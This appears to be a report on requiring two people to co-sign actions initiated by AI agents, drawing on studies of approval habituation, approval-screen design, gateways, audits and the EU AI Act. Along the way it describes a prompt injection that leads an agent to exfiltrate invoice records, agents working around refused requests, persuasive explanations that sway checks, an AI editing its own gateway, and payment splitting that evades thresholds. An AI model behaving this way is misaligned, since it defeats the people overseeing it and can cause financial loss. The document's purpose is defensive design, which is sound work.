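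One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that an AI model had not already approved. A third group first set four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of unwanted actions, about 40 per cent, compared with 54 per cent in the group with the AI model and 60 per cent in the group that judged everything. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules did little without their input. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

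When a prompt for an unwanted action appeared, the rule-writers approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent in the group that judged every action. The reason is unclear. Writing the rules may have made them feel safer and therefore less careful, the effect Sagan feared extra guards would have at nuclear plants, but Yan did not test this. The groups also saw different sets of prompts, because rule-writers got no prompts for the kinds of action they had chosen "never" for.

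In the second group, the AI model correctly referred all seven unwanted actions to a human, but the humans approved 46 per cent of them. This result is just as relevant to co-signing, because picking out the right actions for review is of limited use if the reviewer approves nearly half of them.

Yan judged which actions were "unwanted" based on the assigned tasks, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. That can't explain all the approvals, because rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 prompts for unwanted actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the assistant should never take. Nothing real was at stake in the study. Yan also assigned some of the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, but the first 100 submissions, from before that change, gave a similar result.

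Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control, so an organisation can't rely on approvers to say whether its approval system works.

### Why people approve

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said "I stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

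Others blamed the pace of work. One developer complained that it defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another admitted to reading nothing when he had three hours left to deliver.

In the survey, 77 per cent said they check more closely when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent when a request is unexpected. If that is accurate, people might examine a short list of high-consequence actions better than they examine prompts in general. But self-reports are weak evidence of behaviour, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous and presumably unexpected.

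An agent may continue with a task after a person refuses its requests. One interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different method. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits he had tried to set. Agents are often designed to do this, because a blocked agent that finds a safer method is more useful than one that gives up. For a co-signer, however, it resembles a payment being passed from one supervisor to the next until someone approves it. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach.

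Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. One possible explanation is that people who approve actions carelessly come across more problems.

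Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action in the survey less carefully than other developers did. This is worrying if it is generally true of such workplaces, but the survey relied on volunteers and included only 65 of these developers.

### More work than people can review

An agent can produce work faster than a person can read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. Developers who reviewed the code carefully were not noticeably more careful about approving the agent's actions. Sixty-one per cent of them often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others.

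Reading the code afterwards can't replace checking the action, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program. But the same person has to find time for both checks. Most of the developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent also rated at least half of the supervision tasks on the researchers' list as very or extremely demanding.

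*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over several months as they repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell by half. Reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on the code by the end. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog.

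Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best explains this. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything. But the agents may also have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The drop in comments fits either explanation, since reviewers would have less to comment on if the code had improved.

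Requiring co-signing for only a few kinds of action would reduce this pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests capping each reviewer's load and slowing the agents down when requests exceed the cap.

### Showing the consequence

Some harmful actions look harmless even to an approver who reads every word of the request. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. While working, the agent reads a document containing hidden instructions that cause it to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Because the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, the approver can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with the agent's earlier copying of the records.

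Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, used this example to design a screen that makes the connection for the approver. It shows the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The approver still has to judge whether the action breaks the instruction.

The researchers tested it on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmless and six harmful requests using one of four screens.

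| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

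Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but only 20 people used each screen, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The consequence screen did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

The consequence screen gives better information but takes longer to read. Judging 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with it, compared with about 27 minutes with the short description. The longer reading time is manageable for a handful of serious actions a day, but a developer who gets hundreds of prompts would probably stop reading them.

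Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Even with the shortest description, they refused 45 per cent of the harmful requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers refused when a session contained only one. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main danger where harmful requests are rare. A co-signer of real AI-initiated actions would see harmful requests rarely, much like Anthropic's testers.

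### Explanations that persuade

Hossain and colleagues take the facts on their screen from an independent record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own description. One reason is that an agent can produce a convincing argument for a bad action as easily as for a good one.

Anthropic takes the same precaution with its automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. Otherwise, an agent might write that the user had already approved something similar, or that a file it was about to delete was certainly its own, and the check might accept the claim. When Anthropic also gave the check the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Persuasive explanations may not have been the only cause, because Anthropic added both kinds of text at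 once and the extra length may have made the important facts harder to find.

This test was of software, and none of these studies measured how much an agent's arguments sway a human approver. People normally see the agent's explanations, though, and two-thirds of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they check the agent's reasoning or logs to understand its work. If an automated check is shielded from an agent's arguments, it would be odd to assume that a tired person can resist them.

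### Would a second approver help?

All of these studies tested people who approved or refused alone. There appears to be no published experiment in which two people had to approve the same AI-initiated action. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they already do something similar by requiring additional human review for high-risk changes, but the survey did not measure how many errors the extra review catches.

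The results for single approvers allow a rough estimate for pairs. Two people like Anthropic's testers would each have a 13.6 per cent chance of refusing a dangerous command. If neither made less effort because of the other, and their misses were unrelated, at least one would refuse it 25 per cent of the time. Matching the automated check would take 16 such people. The laboratory pairs described earlier often met neither assumption, so the true figures would probably be worse.

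Giving one approver better evidence may stop more harmful requests than adding a second approver. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, one person with the shortest description stopped 45 per cent of the harmful requests, and one person with the consequence screen stopped 76 per cent. On the same generous assumptions, two people with the shortest description would stop 70 per cent. Legitimate work would be blocked about as often either way, since those two people would both approve 84 per cent of the harmless requests and the one person with the consequence screen approved 86 per cent. Two people with the consequence screen might stop as many as 94 per cent of the harmful requests, though both would have to spend the extra time reading it.

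## What would a co-signing rule for AI-initiated actions need?

The European Union's AI Act already requires a two-person check on AI systems used for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person's face out of a crowd on camera. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

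### Existing law and recent proposals

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are probably among the main users of remote biometric identification, so this exception could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover.

Nobody has to comply yet either, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already in use by then unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

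The two checks may also be less separate than they sound. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's preamble as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, who may already have accepted the match. It also says the system's own logs may be enough to record the checks. "Separately" need not mean that each person decides without knowing the other's answer.

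The two-person requirement applies only when an organisation acts on an identification that an AI system has already made, not when software is about to act by itself. Rules requiring two people to approve an AI agent's own actions appear to be rare. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from a group of government cyber security agencies, recommends that several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adds "human in the loop approval" for high-stakes ones. TechInformed reports that the agencies' examples of actions needing a person's approval include system resets and the deletion of critical records. This approach uses AI agents to supplement one person's judgement, whereas a co-signing rule would add a second person.

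### Blocking the action until both people approve

Telling an AI system to wait for approval is a weak control if the system can act without that approval. The system should therefore not hold the password or key that releases a payment. A separate program, usually called a gateway, should hold it and use it only after two different people have approved the payment.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such a design for agents that manage servers. The agents have no other route to the servers, and each approval is valid only for one exact command and expires if unused. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European rules on electronic payments similarly require the code a customer uses to approve a payment to be tied to the amount and recipient. Under a co-signing rule, both approvals would have to match the same details. If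 the AI system corrected an account number after one person had signed, that person would have to sign again.

The gateway also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes a framework for controlling companies' AI systems. The framework either cancels or holds a request that times out. Either is safe for a payment, as long as the gateway never treats an unanswered request as approved.

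### Evidence the AI system did not write

If an AI system misreads an invoice for $4,500 as $45,000 and also writes the summary for the co-signers, the summary will give $45,000 too, and both people will find that the payment matches it. Software outside the AI system's control should show them the invoice as the supplier sent it, the original order, and the supplier's account number from a register that the AI system can't edit. Thieves had to break in to control what staff saw at Bangladesh Bank and Bybit, but an AI system that prepares its own approval screen has that control from the start.

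Kodathala and colleagues tested this change on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30 per cent of bad requests when the agent described the action and 98 per cent when trusted software did. With the software's descriptions, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled bad ones. The experiment had no human approvers, so the gain for people could be much smaller.

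Two co-signers who read the same screen can make the same mistake, even if the screen is trustworthy. One remedy is to have them start from different records. One could begin with the invoice and work back to the order, while the other begins by asking the warehouse what arrived. Both should still look at everything before voting, because if they divided the records, only one of them would check a false account number.

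The records also have to stay reliable after the decision. The agencies' guidance would give AI agents no write access to logs. According to TechInformed, the guidance would also hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

### Votes, test cases and refusals

Each co-signer should vote and give a short reason before seeing the other's vote or talking about the request. A split vote should block the action. The two can then discuss it, and the software should let either of them change an approval to a refusal at any time, but allow a change from refusal to approval only if someone adds new evidence to the record, such as written confirmation from the supplier. Otherwise the more reluctant person may give in, as officials often did in the Munich bribery experiment.

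To find out whether co-signers catch faulty requests, the organisation has to plant some among the real ones and score each person separately. The gateway must recognise the planted requests and block them even if both people approve. With one planted request each working day, a co-signer would face 50 in ten weeks. Someone who caught 40 would score 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to identify a co-signer who approves nearly everything, but not to rank two good ones.

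The same tests measure how far the two people's mistakes overlap. Suppose each misses 10 of the 50 requests, or 20 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about two of the same requests. If they both miss six, the correlation r in the earlier formula is 0.5, and the pair lets through three times as many errors. The organisation could then change the evidence or the pairing and see whether r falls.

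Planted requests should also help prevent habituation, because a co-signer who sees one every day has a reason to keep looking. But they have to resemble real failures, or people will learn to spot only the tests. Managers should be careful about punishing low scores. At Malmstrom, pressure for perfect marks led launch officers to share answers, and co-signers under similar pressure could warn each other which requests were tests. It is better to retrain people after a bad month and remove those who don't improve. The score should also count refusals of harmless requests as errors, since otherwise someone who refused everything would look perfect.

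Co-signers must be able to refuse real requests without extra effort or penalty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how protections could fail, says that reviewers need "a practical ability to refuse or interrupt the action". For a payments team, this would mean that refusing takes no more clicks than approving, that nobody's bonus depends on how many requests go through, and that neither co-signer reports to the other or to the manager who wants the payment. The refusal must also bind the AI system, so the gateway should hold any later request that would have much the same effect, such as a payment to the same supplier through a different account, and send it back to the people who refused.

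### Choosing the signers and counting the independent ones

The gateway should draw co-signers at random for each request if the pool is large enough, while a small team can rely on compulsory leave. Changing the co-signers may also make it harder for the AI system to influence them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that a misaligned agent, one pursuing aims its users don't share, could gradually persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions.

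An audit then has to establish how many independent parties it takes to get an action approved. That number, the effective quorum, can be smaller than the number of signatures required, as the table shows for a two-signature rule.

| Arrangement | Who could force a payment through | Effective quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, each controlling their own account and token | Both people together | 2 |
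| One person keeps a colleague's password and token during the colleague's leave | That person | 1 |
| One administrator can reset both accounts and issue new tokens | The administrator | 1 |
| The AI system can change the gateway's software | The AI system | 1, with no human needed |

A third co-signer would not help in the last two cases. Auditors would have to list every person and program that can add co-signers, reset their accounts, change the spending threshold or edit the gateway. They could also give a tester one person's access and ask the tester to try to push through a harmless payment. The audit needs repeating whenever access changes, because a forgotten permission gave the Ronin thieves their fifth signature. An organisation whose AI agents write its software or run its help desk should check especially carefully for the situation in the table's last row.

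Approvals by other AI systems need the same scrutiny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that checks may fail together if they share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption. Approvals from five agents that share a model and a database may be closer to one check than to five.

### Emergencies

Anyone on duty should be able to stop the AI system without a second signature. Article 14 requires a similar power for high-risk AI systems, through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

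Some protective actions can't wait either. If an AI system detects an intruder at 3 a.m. and proposes to disconnect a server, finding two co-signers could take too long. The organisation could let one person approve a short list of reversible measures for an hour and require a second signature to extend them. It would have to decide beforehand what happens when the hour ends, because reconnecting a server automatically could let the intruder back in. If that is a risk, the server should stay disconnected while the gateway keeps requesting a second signature.

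Releasing money should never qualify for the emergency exception, since a fraudster would claim that the payment was urgent. Someone who was not involved should review each use of the exception the next working day. If staff use it every week, the organisation probably has too few co-signers on the night shift.

### What does not carry over from human initiators

A clerk who invents a supplier risks dismissal and prison, but an AI system risks neither. An organisation can prevent further harm by shutting down a system that makes bad requests, but there is no good reason to expect the prospect of shutdown to deter the system as the prospect of dismissal would deter a clerk. Naming an employee who answers for the system's requests, and who is barred from co-signing them, restores some accountability, though that employee can fairly be blamed only for what they could control. The agencies' guidance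 recommends defining legal accountability in advance, but notes that when several agents share the planning, lookups and execution of a payment, it may be hard to tell which one caused an error.

AI agents also act faster than a dishonest clerk, who has to type each false payment and can enter only so many before someone notices. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed standard for checking agents' actions before they take effect, says that agents carry out hundreds of actions a minute. One misread instruction could therefore produce a day's worth of bad requests before anyone has read the first. The gateway should stop accepting requests when the queue is longer than the co-signers can clear.

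An AI system can also divide one large action into many small ones. If payments above $50,000 need co-signing, six payments of $49,000 can move $294,000 without anyone seeing them. If the system's task is to pay suppliers promptly and small payments clear at once, it may split payments because that is the quickest method, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. Clerks split payments too, but software can do it across hundreds of suppliers and accounts.

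Harm can also build up from steps that are each permitted, such as reading customer records and then sending an email, so Errico's proposed system evaluates each action together with what the agent has already done. For payments, the gateway could keep a running total for each supplier and require co-signing once the total passes the threshold. A daily cap on all unsigned payments would limit the damage if the agent spread the money among connected suppliers that the gateway treated as separate.

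### The work involved in checking 2,000 payments

Suppose an AI system handles 2,000 payments a day for a company. If two co-signers work together for six hours a day and spend ten minutes on each payment, they can review 36 payments a day.

| Share co-signed | Cases a day | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1 |
| 10% | 200 | 6 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 56 |

At 1 per cent, the pair finishes in three hours and 20 minutes and has time for planted requests and difficult cases. At 10 per cent, six pairs can review 216 cases, which leaves room for only 16 tests or delays. If one pair is away, the other five can review only 180, so 20 payments wait until the next day. If managers double the list to 400 cases without hiring anyone, two people can still approve every case, but they have less than five and a half minutes for each.

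Payments that nobody co-signs can also add up to a large loss. If the 20 co-signed payments are the ones above $50,000, the remaining 1,980 could total up to $99 million a day. If they normally total $4 million, a daily cap of $5 million would greatly reduce the possible loss without adding any payments to co-sign on an ordinary day.

### Delay and cost

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that reviewing requests by hand creates a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of using agents, and that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving carelessly. It proposes a quorum of varied AI validators instead. This is a good argument against co-signing everything, but a much weaker one against co-signing 20 of 2,000 payments a day, because the rest go through without waiting and few suppliers will mind being paid in the afternoon instead of the morning.

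Cost is another reason to keep the list of actions that need co-signing short. If each co-signer costs $60 an hour, ten minutes of two people's time costs $20. If the pair stops half of the bad requests it sees, checking payments of $100,000 that the company could not recover pays for itself when more than one request in 2,500 is bad. For unrecoverable payments of $1,000, more than one in 25 would have to be bad. These estimates leave out the cost of wrongly refusing good payments, and they assume a catch rate that would need to be measured by testing. They still suggest that a long list would waste most of the money spent on it.

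### False assurance

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green raises a more fundamental objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. The promise of oversight can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and it leaves frontline staff to take the blame when the algorithm fails.

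*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the UK Post Office as an example of how far misplaced trust in software can go. Its faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those who relied on the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. The system did not use AI, and many people had a chance to doubt it.

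Green's criticism applies fully to a rule that requires only two signatures. Most of the policies he examined concern algorithms that advise officials, whereas a gateway that blocks payments can guarantee that two people's accounts took part, though not that either person thought about the payment. Green would require an organisation to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before adopting it. Planted requests could supply that evidence. If two trained co-signers with good records still miss most of the faulty requests, the sensible response is to stop letting the AI system initiate that kind of action, because a third signature would mainly make the arrangement look safer.

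In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux starts from much the same evidence but still sees a role for human overseers. He argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or badly motivated, as democracies are designed around distrust of those in power. His principles include collective decisions and mandates that expire, which correspond closely to co-signing and rotation. He also finds that the AI Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

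The two positions are compatible if the organisation also distrusts the rule itself. Laux's approach is a reason for an organisation to score its co-signers and audit the people who administer the gateway, and Green's is a reason to be ready to conclude from the scores that co-signing has failed. Neither work tested a two-person rule for AI agents, so both support the design only by argument.

### Would an automated check do better?

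Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that its testers saw, while the testers refused fewer than 14 per cent. On those figures, a company that had to choose should pick the software over one hurried person.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives two reasons not to rely on software alone. Hidden instructions that mislead an agent might also mislead the AI model checking it. And some requests are ambiguous in ways that no model can resolve, because the missing fact is what a particular person wants. For example, a payment to a new supplier may look correct in every record even though the finance director has decided not to make it. The paper also cites industry practice, reporting that none of the 21 commercial agent systems it examined in April 2026 let an AI model alone decide whether an action was safe. That evidence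 was soon outdated, because Anthropic made its automated check the default for Claude Code within months.

A company can also use both, with software checking all 2,000 payments and people co-signing the 20 most serious. If the software stops 89 per cent of bad requests and the co-signers stop half of the rest, together they would stop between 94 and 95 per cent. The co-signers would add less if they tended to miss the same bad requests as the software.

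Co-signers may check less carefully, as second checkers did in the Berlin experiments, because the software has already passed everything they see. Hiding the software's verdict until they have voted would not be enough, since they would still know that it blocks bad requests before they arrive. The company could send them some of the blocked requests without marking them, while the gateway ensures that these never take effect. This would provide a steady supply of realistic test cases and might also reveal good payments that the software had wrongly stopped.

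Over time, the results could justify using fewer people. American drug factories are already allowed to replace one of two people with automated equipment for certain steps, provided that one person checks that the equipment worked properly. A company could likewise let software replace the second co-signer on an AI system's payments, one kind of payment at a time, once that co-signer had gone a long time without catching anything that the software and the first co-signer had both missed. The company would have to keep planting requests after that, because an updated AI system may start making different mistakes.
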